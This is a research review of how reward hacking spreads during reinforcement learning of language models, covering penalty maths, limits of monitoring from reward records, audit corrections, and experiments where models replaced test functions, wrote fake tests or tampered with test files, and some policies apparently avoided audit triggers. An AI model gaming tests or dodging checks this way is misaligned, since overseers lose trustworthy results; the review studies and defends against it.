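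Halfway through this run, honest solving is still well over 90%, because the exploit grows slowly while it is rare. A long period without visible cheating is therefore weak evidence that honest solving is safe, though a developer who inspected the run at that point might reasonably conclude that training favoured it. Stopping there would still leave a mostly honest policy. Small groups of rollouts could extend the honest phase, since an exploit that appears in 2% of rollouts is absent from about 85% of groups of 8.

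*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion about starting points. In its simulations, the strategies that a model tries first can determine the solution it learns. The paper focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. In the three-behaviour example, the starting shares determine how long honest solving leads, but not which behaviour has the higher reward.

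### What different penalties preserve

A lower-reward behaviour can persist indefinitely only if the objective contains something besides reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this point about language models in general. When the objective is reward alone, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring answers, because any probability on other answers lowers the expected reward. This collapse happens even when the reward measures exactly what people want, so exploits do not cause it, though they make its consequences worse.

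Reward optimisation usually includes a KL penalty on the policy's distance from the reference policy, which can be measured in two ways. Reverse KL, the more common, averages over the current policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the optimal policies under the two penalties, which differ greatly in their effect on a minority behaviour.

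With a reverse-KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-behaviour example this gives

honest share / exploit share = (reference ratio) × e^(−0.4/β)

Starting from a reference policy that is half honest, a penalty weight β of 0.1 makes the ratio e⁻⁴, or 0.018, so about 1.8% of answers remain honest. This matches the honest share found earlier after ten units of replicator time, because the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty is exactly the point that the replicator equation reaches from the reference policy at time 1/β. The penalty works like stopping training early, except that the policy stays at the stopping point however long training continues.

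Honest solving would recover if something pushed it below 1.8%, because the penalty favours it more strongly as its share falls. It therefore passes the invasion test, but it ends up too rare to be much use. The penalty is weak because it stays limited even when a policy abandons a behaviour completely. A policy that drops honest solving altogether is only ln 2, or 0.69, away from the half-honest reference. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for that move is 0.069, while the average reward rises by 0.2.

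Under forward KL, the cost of dropping a behaviour that the reference policy uses is infinite. The best policy gives each answer a probability of

β × (reference probability) / (λ − reward)

where λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the example with β = 0.1, λ is about 1.056, and honest solving gets 0.05 / 0.456, or 11%.

Forward KL preserves more of the minority behaviour than reverse KL, but the amount still depends on the reward gap. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, all the lower-earning strategies together can keep at most β times their combined reference share divided by the reward gap, which is 12.5% in this example. Halving β halves that ceiling. Under reverse KL, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the ratio of honest solving to the exploit, which cuts honest solving from 1.8%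 to 0.03%.

Both penalties also preserve less honest solving when it is rare in the reference policy. If it makes up only 2% of the reference's answers, a penalty weight of 0.1 leaves it at about 0.04% of the trained policy's answers under reverse KL and 0.4% under forward KL. Updating the reference during training can also make honest solving rarer. If developers replace the reference with the current policy each time training converges, further training under reverse KL multiplies the honest-to-exploit ratio by another 0.018 after each replacement.

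An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. It is equivalent to a reverse-KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every possible answer the same probability. Because the bonus applies to individual wordings rather than behaviours, a behaviour that the policy can express in many ways gets more support than one it can express in only a few. The bonus also supports incorrect answers. In Lochab and colleagues' 20-output experiment, a stronger bonus kept the correct outputs more evenly balanced but moved more probability to incorrect ones.

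Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding a penalty on similarity. It takes every pair of answers, multiplies their probabilities by a measure of how alike they are, and adds up the results. Probability that piles up on similar answers then costs more than the same probability spread over different ones. Suppose the measure treats two honest answers as identical, two exploits as identical, and an honest answer and an exploit as completely different. This gives each behaviour its own niche. With w as the penalty's weight, the objective becomes

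0.6p + 1.0(1 − p) − w × (p² + (1 − p)²)

and it is highest at p = 0.5 − 0.1/w. Honest solving survives only if w exceeds 0.2. At 0.4 it keeps 25% of answers. This is the same charge for being common that appeared in the ecological comparison, with c equal to 2w.

| Weight of the penalty | Honest share, reverse KL | Honest share, forward KL | Honest share, similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 0% |
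| 0.1 | 1.8% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 29% | 25% |

The table shows that the two KL penalties always keep some honest solving, while the similarity penalty keeps none until its weight passes a threshold. However, the similarity penalty works without an honest reference policy, because it pushes towards an even balance from any starting point that includes both behaviours. The table can't be used to rank the penalties, because the weights are not equivalent across columns.

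If a developer draws 16 rollouts for a task, the chance of getting at least one honest attempt depends on the penalty. At a weight of 0.1, it is 1 − 0.982¹⁶, or about 25%, under reverse KL and about 84% under forward KL. Under the similarity penalty at 0.4, where the honest share is 25%, the chance is 99%.

The 25% figure generously assumes that the similarity measure rates an honest answer and an exploit as completely different. If it rates them as half alike, perhaps because both are Python patches to the same file, the threshold for w doubles to 0.4, and the weight that produced the 25% figure preserves no honest answers. In general, the threshold is 0.2 / (1 − s), where s is the similarity between the two behaviours, so no weight is enough if the measure rates them as identical.

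Honest solving is harder to preserve when there are several kinds of exploit, even if the measure separates every behaviour perfectly. If the policy can either delete the tests or exit early, and the measure treats these as two niches, each exploit receives a smaller penalty because each is less common. With m kinds of exploit, honest solving needs a weight above 0.2 × m to survive. At a weight of 0.4, a second kind of exploit is enough to eliminate honest solving.

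If the weight is raised above 0.8, even a behaviour that earns no reward can gain a share, because being rare is worth more than passing the tests. Honest solving has reached only 37.5% by then. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe the same limit for correct and incorrect answers. They suggest keeping the penalty on correct answers below the reward for correctness, and applying it only to answers that pass the checker, to avoid rewarding variety among wrong answers. Under this rule, an exploit that passes would count as a correct answer.

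### When skills change and tasks interact

All these calculations assume fixed rewards, but a policy gets better at what it practises. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio falls by the reward gap summed over time. If practice closes the gap steadily from 0.4 to zero over ten units, the log-ratio falls by 2 and honest solving drops from half the answers to 12%. If closing the gap takes twenty units, honest solving drops to 1.8%. Honest solving then stays at that level, apart from drift, because equal rewards don't restore its lost share. Under the plain gradient, its rarity also continues to put it at a disadvantage.

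The behavioral selection model extends this kind of reasoning from visible behaviours to the internal computations that produce them. It calls these computations cognitive patterns and describes a network's decisions as their combined effect. A pattern's influence, which is often limited to particular contexts, is how much the network's actions would change if the pattern were removed. Training increases the influence of patterns that lead to rewarded actions, whether or not developers intended them.

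Very different patterns can produce the same rewarded actions. One network might pass tests because it has a collection of habits specific to coding tasks, another because it reasons about how to obtain reward, and a third because it pursues a long-term goal that requires developers to deploy it. If all three lead to the highest reward, selection by reward does not favour any of them. The intended pattern, such as trying to fix a bug, is at a disadvantage wherever a flawed test gives more reward to something else.

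In the model, the pattern with the highest reward can lose, because the outcome depends heavily on which patterns a network has before reinforcement learning and which actions it happens to try. An exploit that never occurs in a rollout cannot gain influence, so honest solving may survive because training ends before the policy discovers the exploit. If a crude version of an exploit is penalised early, the policy may stop trying anything like it and never find the subtle version that would have been rewarded. Developers add another round of selection when they test finished models and discard those that behave badly.

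*Physics of RL* turns part of this into equations. It considers reward-seeking, which it defines loosely as habitual reasoning about how to achieve reward, followed by acting on it. Each rollout either contains such reasoning or doesn't, so the average reward on a task is

q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀

where q is the probability of reward-seeking, s₁ is the average reward with it and s₀ is the average reward without it. All three quantities change during training. Each way of working improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, at a speed that the post calls its learnability, and both can eventually reach the maximum reward.

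Reward-seeking and the alternative can both become perfect, so which one wins depends on their starting rewards and how quickly they improve. Reward-seeking can win on a single task if it starts with a higher average reward and the alternative doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win without an initial lead if it improves fast enough to pull ahead early. Once one behaviour dominates, the other gets little practice and stops improving.

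The same race could occur between honest solving and an exploit. An exploit such as exiting early may need almost no practice, while a model improves slowly at fixing real bugs. Honest solving could in principle reach a pass rate of 100% and close the gap, but it needs enough rollouts, and the exploit takes those away. Temporarily restricting the exploit might therefore have a lasting effect if honest solving improved in the meantime. Otherwise, the exploit would regain its advantage when the restriction ended.

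When a model trains on many tasks, an update on one task also changes behaviour on others, an effect called transfer. If a tenth of the improvement on each of 100 tasks transfers to every other task, a skill improves about eleven times as fast as it would on one task alone. A skill that does not transfer gains nothing from the other 99 tasks. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking starts with a higher average reward and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill. More varied training then makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more different tasks it needs to take over, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

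Transfer between tasks could favour either honest solving or exploits. A trick that depends on one faulty test script is useless elsewhere, so varied tasks would favour general programming skill. But a habit of looking for weaknesses in the scorer might transfer better than any particular programming skill. The equations do not show which is more common in practice. They also assume that getting better at the task without reward-seeking does not help rollouts that include reward-seeking. The post considers this assumption unrealistic and proposes experiments to measure the quantities in real models.

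Barzdukas and colleagues showed in an artificial setting that selection on one set of tasks can remove a behaviour on another set. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels, and the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name.

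The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Bob's way of answering earned nothing on A questions, so it also disappeared from B questions, where it was the useful one and training had never penalised it. The same pattern appeared in models from three families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the names with different reasoning languages, English and Chinese.

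The researchers built these linked behaviours deliberately, and a naturally trained model may not link its conduct on different tasks so tightly. But where such links exist, an exploit that earns more reward on some tasks can also displace honest solving on the tasks where honest solving is well rewarded, so protecting it on those tasks alone is not enough.

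## Why the reward record cannot tell honest work from an exploit

A training procedure needs some way to recognise honest solving in order to protect it. The reward does not provide one, because a fixed bug and a faked pass both earn 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) assumes that the checker accepts or rejects each answer by fixed rules. It derives when training makes hacked answers more common, and proves that the record of a training run is not, in general, enough to identify which accepted answers are hacked.

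### When the hacked share grows

Correct answers pass the check and do what the task requires. Hacked answers pass without doing so, through either a trick or a mistake that the tests miss. Rejected answers fail the check. G, H and N are the probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected answers under the current policy. The average reward is R = G + H, and the hacked share, h = H / R, is the fraction of accepted answers that are hacked.

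Let s_G be the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the logarithm of G fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way. When training follows the reward gradient exactly, ln(H / G) grows at the rate

R(1 − R) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h × |s_H − s_G|²]

The dot product of two directions is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. The hacked share grows if and only if the term in brackets is positive.

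Moya and colleagues call the term with h the hack bias. Hacked answers make up a fraction h of the rewarded answers, so they contribute that fraction of the training update. The hack bias is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows as hacked answers spread.

The other term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also shifts the policy from correct answers towards hacked ones. This might happen if reading the test files helps a model fix bugs but helps it even more to fake a pass. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

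The simplest policy has one answer of each kind and a separate softmax score for each. Its leakage is −1 and its hack bias is 2h. The hacked share then grows only if hacked answers already outnumber correct ones, which is the advantage of being common described earlier.

The two-behaviour example has no such protection, because successful and failed honest attempts come from the same behaviour. An update changes both in the same proportion, so the leakage is zero. Only the hack bias remains, so the hacked share grows from any starting point. At an even split, R is 0.8 and h is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which gives a growth rate of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.1.

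The share of correct answers (G) can rise even as the hacked share (h) grows, because G = R × (1 − h), where R is the average reward. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the hacked share rises from 20% to 40%, correct answers increase from 48% to 54%. If the hacked share reaches 60% instead, they fall to 36%.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, where the policy makes one choice per prompt. They used eight prompts with 48 possible answers each, so they could calculate every gradient exactly. All runs started with two thirds of answers accepted.

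| Initial hacked share | Initial hack bias | Initial leakage | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | Rise |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | Fall |

They then kept the initial hacked share at 30% and varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected answers. At a leakage of +1, correct answers declined after a brief rise, while at −3 they increased throughout. Two training runs can therefore start with the same mix of answers and end differently.

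### Swapping the labels

The training record used in the proofs contains every prompt, answer and reward, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step. It leaves out only information about correctness other than the checker's verdicts.

Suppose the accepted answers fall into two groups, A and B. Either the A answers are correct and the B answers are hacked, or the reverse. The checker behaves identically in both cases, since it accepts both groups.

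If the same training procedure runs in both worlds with the same initial weights and random numbers, the policy samples the same first answer, the checker gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. Each later step is therefore also the same in both worlds, so the two complete records are identical.

Three limits follow from variations on this argument:

- **Detection.** Compare a world that contains hacked answers with one in which every accepted answer is correct. The records match, so an alarm based on the record goes off equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
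- **Identification.** Whatever label a monitor gives to an accepted answer, that label is right in one of the swapped worlds and wrong in the other. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This holds even if developers know that some answers are hacked, because both worlds contain hacked answers.
- **Control.** Suppose a controller adjusts each update to reduce hacked answers without reducing correct ones. In one world it must make B rarer without making A rarer, and in the other it must do the reverse. It sees the same record in both, so it makes the same adjustment and fails in at least one.

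Collecting more data from the same checker or adding randomness does not help, because neither gives any information about whether the reward came from honest work or an exploit.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an earlier result of this kind, illustrated by a robot that observes high reward when it stands in the shower. That reward may be an error, but so may the reward it would observe for baking cakes instead. Without some assumption about how rewards can go wrong, the robot has no basis for choosing between the two activities.

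### What a niche can protect without labels

A niching method can still preserve variety, because that only requires telling behaviours apart. In the two-behaviour example, honest solving earned 0.6, and a similarity penalty with a weight of 0.4 kept it at 25% of answers. But the same rewards could come from honest solving that passes every time and an exploit that the tests catch 40% of the time. The penalty would then keep the exploit at 25% of answers.

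A low reward is therefore no evidence of honesty, and a mechanism that sees only rewards may spend its protection on the wrong behaviour.

Penalties that restrain training in general have the same limitation. A KL penalty, for example, restricts how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards honest answers. Moya and colleagues show that, for a policy that starts at its reference, a KL penalty of weight β limits the change in H to the square root of (1 − R₀) / (2β), where R₀ is the initial average reward. In the two-behaviour example, R₀ is 0.8 when the policy starts from an even split. A weight of 1 then limits the change to 32 percentage points, but a weight of 0.1 limits it only to 100 points, which rules nothing out.

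They also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises a policy when small changes to its weights would sharply change the reward. They evaluated the same bandit runs under two opposite labellings of which answers were correct and which were hacked. Without the penalty, every recorded update reduced hacked answers without reducing correct ones under the first labelling, and none did under the second. With the strongest penalty, none did under the first labelling, and fewer than a quarter did under the second. Tuning the penalty changed which labelling benefited, and the rewards gave no way to tell which labelling was true.

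### How far the limits reach

The assumption of a fixed checker fits test suites well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the natural errors of test suites as persistent, meaning that a suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. Adding tests during training supplies new information about correctness, but the same limits apply to whatever passes the enlarged suite.

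Replacing fixed rules with a learned verifier may introduce new errors. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were considerably more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers. During reinforcement learning, however, policies found patterns that the model-based verifiers wrongly accepted, which inflated the rewards.

Moya and colleagues also assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. In the two-behaviour example, this holds only if the 40% of honest attempts that fail all contain real mistakes. The three limits still hold if the tests reject some sound fixes, because wrongful rejections only add to the uncertainty about which answers are correct. But a fall in hacked answers would no longer imply a rise in total correctness, since correct answers that the checker rejects may be disappearing too.

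Most importantly, these limits apply only to guarantees across every possible labelling. A monitor can still work well on a particular task if its designers know something that rules out one of the swapped worlds. For example, the record includes the text of each answer, so a programmer who reads a patch that deletes the tests can tell that it is an exploit and rule out the world in which it counts as honest work.

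In the tasks in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but it can cheat by listing each example's label. A real rule still works when the task is restated in a logically equivalent form, while a list of labels does not. In controlled training, checking only the original examples produced this shortcut, and checking equivalent versions eliminated it.

A well-chosen behaviour descriptor, the set of features that a niching algorithm uses to sort policies, could supply similar knowledge. For example, sorting patches by whether they interfere with the tests would separate behaviours that developers have reason to value differently, while sorting them by length would preserve variety of no known value. Inoculation prompting, which openly asks for a known exploit during training, also requires developers to know in advance what the exploit looks like.

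Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems in which an answer could define its own test function, which the grader then ran. The presence of such a function is easy to detect and would make a good descriptor, but a niche based on it would have to be created early in training. By the last ten steps of a run without any countermeasure, 98% of answers defined a test function, including every correct answer, so there were no correct answers without one left to protect.

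A policy may also learn to avoid whatever triggers a check. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked answers whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. Just below that threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth distribution would contain, compared with 0.1% more when they checked at random. The difference is only suggestive, because its confidence interval includes zero.

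### Correcting the update with audits

An audit, which determines whether an accepted answer is really correct, rules out every labelling that disagrees with its result. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust the direction of training. With g as the reward gradient and e as the gradient of the probability of audited hacked answers, the weights move in the direction

g − λ × (e − e_g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction and e_g is the part of e that lies along g. Subtracting e alone would make hacked answers rarer, but might also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same weights. Leaving out e_g, a step called projection, ensures that the correction does not alter how fast the average reward is rising at that moment. Since the accepted answers are either correct or hacked, any reduction it makes in hacked answers is matched by an equal gain in correct ones.

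If audits cover every hacked answer the policy produces, hacked answers decline and correct ones increase whenever λ × |e − e_g|² exceeds e · g, the rate at which the reward gradient is adding hacked answers. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the hacked share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) × h₀ + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

where h₀ is the initial hacked share, κ measures how effective the correction remains, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacked answers. The initial share decays, but continuing pressure can leave a remainder of up to D / 4λκ.

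In a bandit with a small neural network, the projected correction increased correct answers and reduced hacked ones throughout the recorded period. Without projection, both kinds of answer fell at first.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker examined only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with five random seeds.

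| Training | Accepted answers audited | Average reward | Correct answers | Hacked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | None | 0.695 | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 0.994 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 0.989 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | One quarter | 0.995 | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 0.997 | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | One quarter | 0.995 | 96.1% | 3.4% |

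Auditing a quarter of accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers were correct with projection and 66% without it.

This is strong evidence that a few correctness labels can reverse the spread of an exploit, but it does not cover the harder case where the exploit earns much more than honest work. Here the model learned to replace digits almost perfectly, so honest work ended up earning nearly as much as copying the hint.

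In the two-behaviour example, with pass rates fixed at 60% for honest solving and 100% for the exploit, the projected correction would do nothing. The policy can change only by shifting between the two, and every shift towards honest solving lowers the average reward. Projection removes any correction that does so. The unprojected correction could still make the shift. In a real network, the projected correction might also work if it could make honest attempts more reliable at the same time.

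Li and colleagues tried projection on arithmetic puzzles that a three-billion-parameter model could cheat at by changing the target number. The original method made the policy collapse within one step, so they changed how it measured directions. They started from a policy that cheated about a quarter of the time and audited 28% of accepted answers. In the last ten of 40 steps, the policy cheated on 64.8% of answers with projection and 15.2% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the result is what one would expect if honest solving could not match the exploit's reward.

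### Changing the reward instead

Developers can also use audits to change the reward directly. Suppose they audit a random fraction α of tasks and give every exploit they catch a reward of zero. The exploit's average reward falls from 1 to 1 − α, while honest solving still earns 0.6. Auditing more than 40% of tasks therefore reverses the advantage. If a caught exploit instead receives a penalty f, so that its reward is −f, its average is

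(1 − α) − α × f = 1 − α(1 + f)

The exploit's expected reward is below honest solving's 0.6 when α exceeds 0.4 / (1 + f), where f is the penalty. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 10%. Above that threshold, honest solving no longer needs a niche to preserve it.

The calculation assumes that audits detect every exploit. If they detect only a fraction d, α × d must exceed the same threshold. Without a penalty, an audit that detects fewer than 40% of exploits cannot reverse the advantage, even if developers audit every task.

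It also assumes that a rollout is either honest or an exploit. In the programming problems that Li and colleagues used, a model could make a real attempt and add a fake test function in case the attempt is wrong. If the attempt is correct, the audit finds nothing wrong. If it is wrong, the fake function may still get it accepted. When caught exploits receive a reward of zero, adding the function doesn't lower the model's expected reward, even if developers audit every accepted answer. When they receive a penalty of f, adding it lowers the expected reward only if α exceeds 1 / (1 + f), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 25% for a penalty of 3.

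The experiments broadly fit this. Auditing every accepted answer without a penalty left exploits at 21%, 1% and 8% of answers in three runs. Full auditing with the equivalent of a penalty of 1 removed them in all three. With the same penalty, auditing a random third of accepted answers, which is below the 50% threshold, left exploits at 36% to 52%.

Li and colleagues made the same audit budget far more effective by auditing the GRPO groups with the fewest passes first, because an exploit gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass. In a group of 16, an exploit's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass and 0.56 if it is one of 12. Auditing a third of accepted answers in this order reduced exploits to at most 0.2%. Correct answers without a fake test function made up 34% to 42% of all answers, compared with about 1% or less under random auditing.

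Raising the penalty is a less reliable way to reduce the number of audits. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so if every pass in a group is an exploit and developers catch them all, a penalty of 4 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. When Li and colleagues audited only 10% of accepted answers with the equivalent of a penalty of 4, exploits fell to about 2%, but then rose to 10% and reached 45% when training continued. When they audited 20% with a penalty of 1, again starting with the groups with the fewest passes, exploits stayed below 0.3% in both runs.

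Wang and colleagues also found that frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones when they trained a chatbot against a learned reward model without dividing by the standard deviation. When they lowered the audit rate, they raised the penalty to keep the product of the two the same, which should deter equally well under a simple economic model of crime. Independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71% of the time when 20% of answers were audited, but only 67% when 2% were audited, about the same as with no audits. They attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few heavily penalised answers dominated the updates when audits were rare.

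All these methods depend on the auditor recognising exploits. If it accepts some exploits as correct, training will favour them, and the audits will add no information that could distinguish them from honest work.

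## Records of exploits overtaking honest solutions

In recorded training runs, exploits overtake honest solving roughly as the equations predict, though less smoothly. When a run ends with a high exploit rate, honest solving may be lost or only suppressed. Experimenters have to remove the exploit and test again to find out which, because the model will return to honest solving only if it was suppressed.

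Exploits also spread between AI agents without training, when one agent reads what another has done and copies it. Unlike training, which can destroy a behaviour by changing a model's weights, copying leaves the weights unchanged, so the same model can still behave honestly in a new session.

### Failed exploits, honest solving and successful exploits

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the exploit condition, the models could also replace the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Training ran for 200 GRPO steps, each using 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

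Training went through three phases. In about the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many rollouts, but the replacements still contained real checks, which the models' own code failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then began replacing the tests again, this time with versions that checked nothing, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

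The first exploits failed and earned little, which explains the middle phase more simply than the plain gradient does, although the plain gradient can produce similar early honest gains. Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in this phase also helped the models find the better exploit, but their experiments do not test this.

Two experiments tested whether the return to exploits depends on how often honest solutions earn reward. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly until training ended, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still turned to the exploit. The second experiment limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit took over in both models. GRPO's scoring may explain part of the effect of difficulty, because honest passes on the same problem reduce an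 exploit's advantage.

After training, Wu and Tang measured how often the models used the exploit when it was available, and how many problems they solved when it was not.

| Model | Exploit available in training? | Exploit rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
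| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |

This case is harder than the two-behaviour example because even the honestly trained Phi-4-mini solved only 15% of the LeetCode problems, while a working exploit passes almost every time.

Removing the exploit did not immediately restore honest solving on LeetCode, where the exploiting Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of problems. On HumanEval and MBPP, two other sets of programming problems, its accuracy was 84% and 92% of the honestly trained model's, so it could evidently still program. It had probably stopped doing so on problems that resembled its training problems, which suggests that the ability was suppressed more than lost. Some of the LeetCode gap may also be skill that the exploiting model never acquired, because the comparison model spent the same 200 steps practising honestly. Continuing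 the training with the exploit blocked would show how quickly honest solving recovers, but Wu and Tang did not do this.

Lowering the reward of suspicious rollouts throughout training helped protect honest solving. These rollouts were identified by a signature of shortcut-taking, found by comparing the models' internal activations on pairs of sentences, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing anything and one about fixing the problem. Penalising rollouts with a strong signature cut Phi-4-mini's final exploit rate to 24.9% and raised its LeetCode accuracy to 12.0%. The sentences were unrelated to programming, so they supplied information about honesty that the test results lacked.

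Reward can also stop tracking honest success in tasks other than programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching, with part of the reward given for making searches, citing sources and following a format. The model learned to collect those points. Its training score stood at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers suspected that a limit on answer length was the cause, but the collapse recurred after they doubled the limit. The accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the model had lost some skill or was using it less.

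### What hastens or delays the takeover

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collects 325 training runs, with 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and the same kind of LeetCode problems. In most runs the model could supply its own tests, and in 20 runs it could pass with code that fitted only the examples in the problem statement. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits.

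The exploit rate before training was not enough to predict onset. Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. A rare shortcut can also spread more than a common one. In the runs with visible examples, many programs passed the examples but were simply wrong in other cases. Deliberately fitting the examples was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated.

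The exploit tended to take over at an earlier training step when there were more rollouts per problem, as one would expect if the exploit is rare at first and small groups often miss it. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so an earlier step does not necessarily mean that the exploit took over after fewer rollouts.

Starting with easy problems, a common practice, also led to earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are too scarce to compete with exploits the model has already found. This explanation would fit Wu and Tang's results.

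A simulator built to look for better orders tracks the probabilities of correct solutions, exploits and other answers for each problem. It learns from real runs how reinforcing a behaviour on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight new combinations of settings on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each combination.

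They then used the simulator to choose four promising orders and tried them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest problems first, most exploit-prone problems first, and most exploit-prone problems last. Honest accuracy before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. A developer who stops at onset would therefore get nearly twice as many steps of mostly honest training. But in ecological terms a better order resembles an equalising mechanism, because it delays the takeover by exploits without making honest solutions coexist with them.

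These runs are better evidence that exploits spread than that honest skill was lost. In the larger set of runs, a rollout is labelled an exploit if it tries to weaken the tests, even if the attempt fails or the program is correct, so more than half of the programs can work even when half of the rollouts are exploits.

Sometimes exploits stop spreading before they overtake honest solutions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier coding problems slowed reward hacking, lowered its final rate and preserved more of the performance gains. The researchers doubled these runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the exploits would spread further with more time, but neither the exploit rate nor performance changed significantly.

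One possible explanation is that honest solving had caught up, so the rewards no longer favoured the exploit. If so, honest solving would keep its share but would not regain any share it lost.

### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

Whether a model finds an exploit also depends on earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle: combine given numbers to reach a target. The problem and the test were in separate files, and the model could edit both, so it could pass honestly or by tampering. The researchers could check each answer against the original puzzle.

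Only two of the eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to tamper, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then preceded GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, a common preparatory step in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The solutions came from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that occasionally tampered when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the test, which left 15,599 examples. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were exploits, which the filter could not remove because it used the same flawed test as the reward.

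After this preparation the models still almost never tampered, but reinforcement learning made some of them start within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with tampering rates above 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to tamper and two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether the resistant models had just seen too few exploits, the researchers fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Three small models now learned to tamper, later with 5% than with the higher proportions. In Llama-3.2-3B the proportion affected only the speed, and all versions reached about 80%. In the other two, both Qwen models, 5% also led to a lower final rate.

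The clearest evidence that exploits displaced honest solving comes from removing them from the fine-tuning data. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever tampered after reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Tampering took over after the same reinforcement learning when the exploits, 1.2% of the data, were left in. Training could therefore have brought honest solving to a high level, where it would have earned only about 0.22 less reward than tampering.

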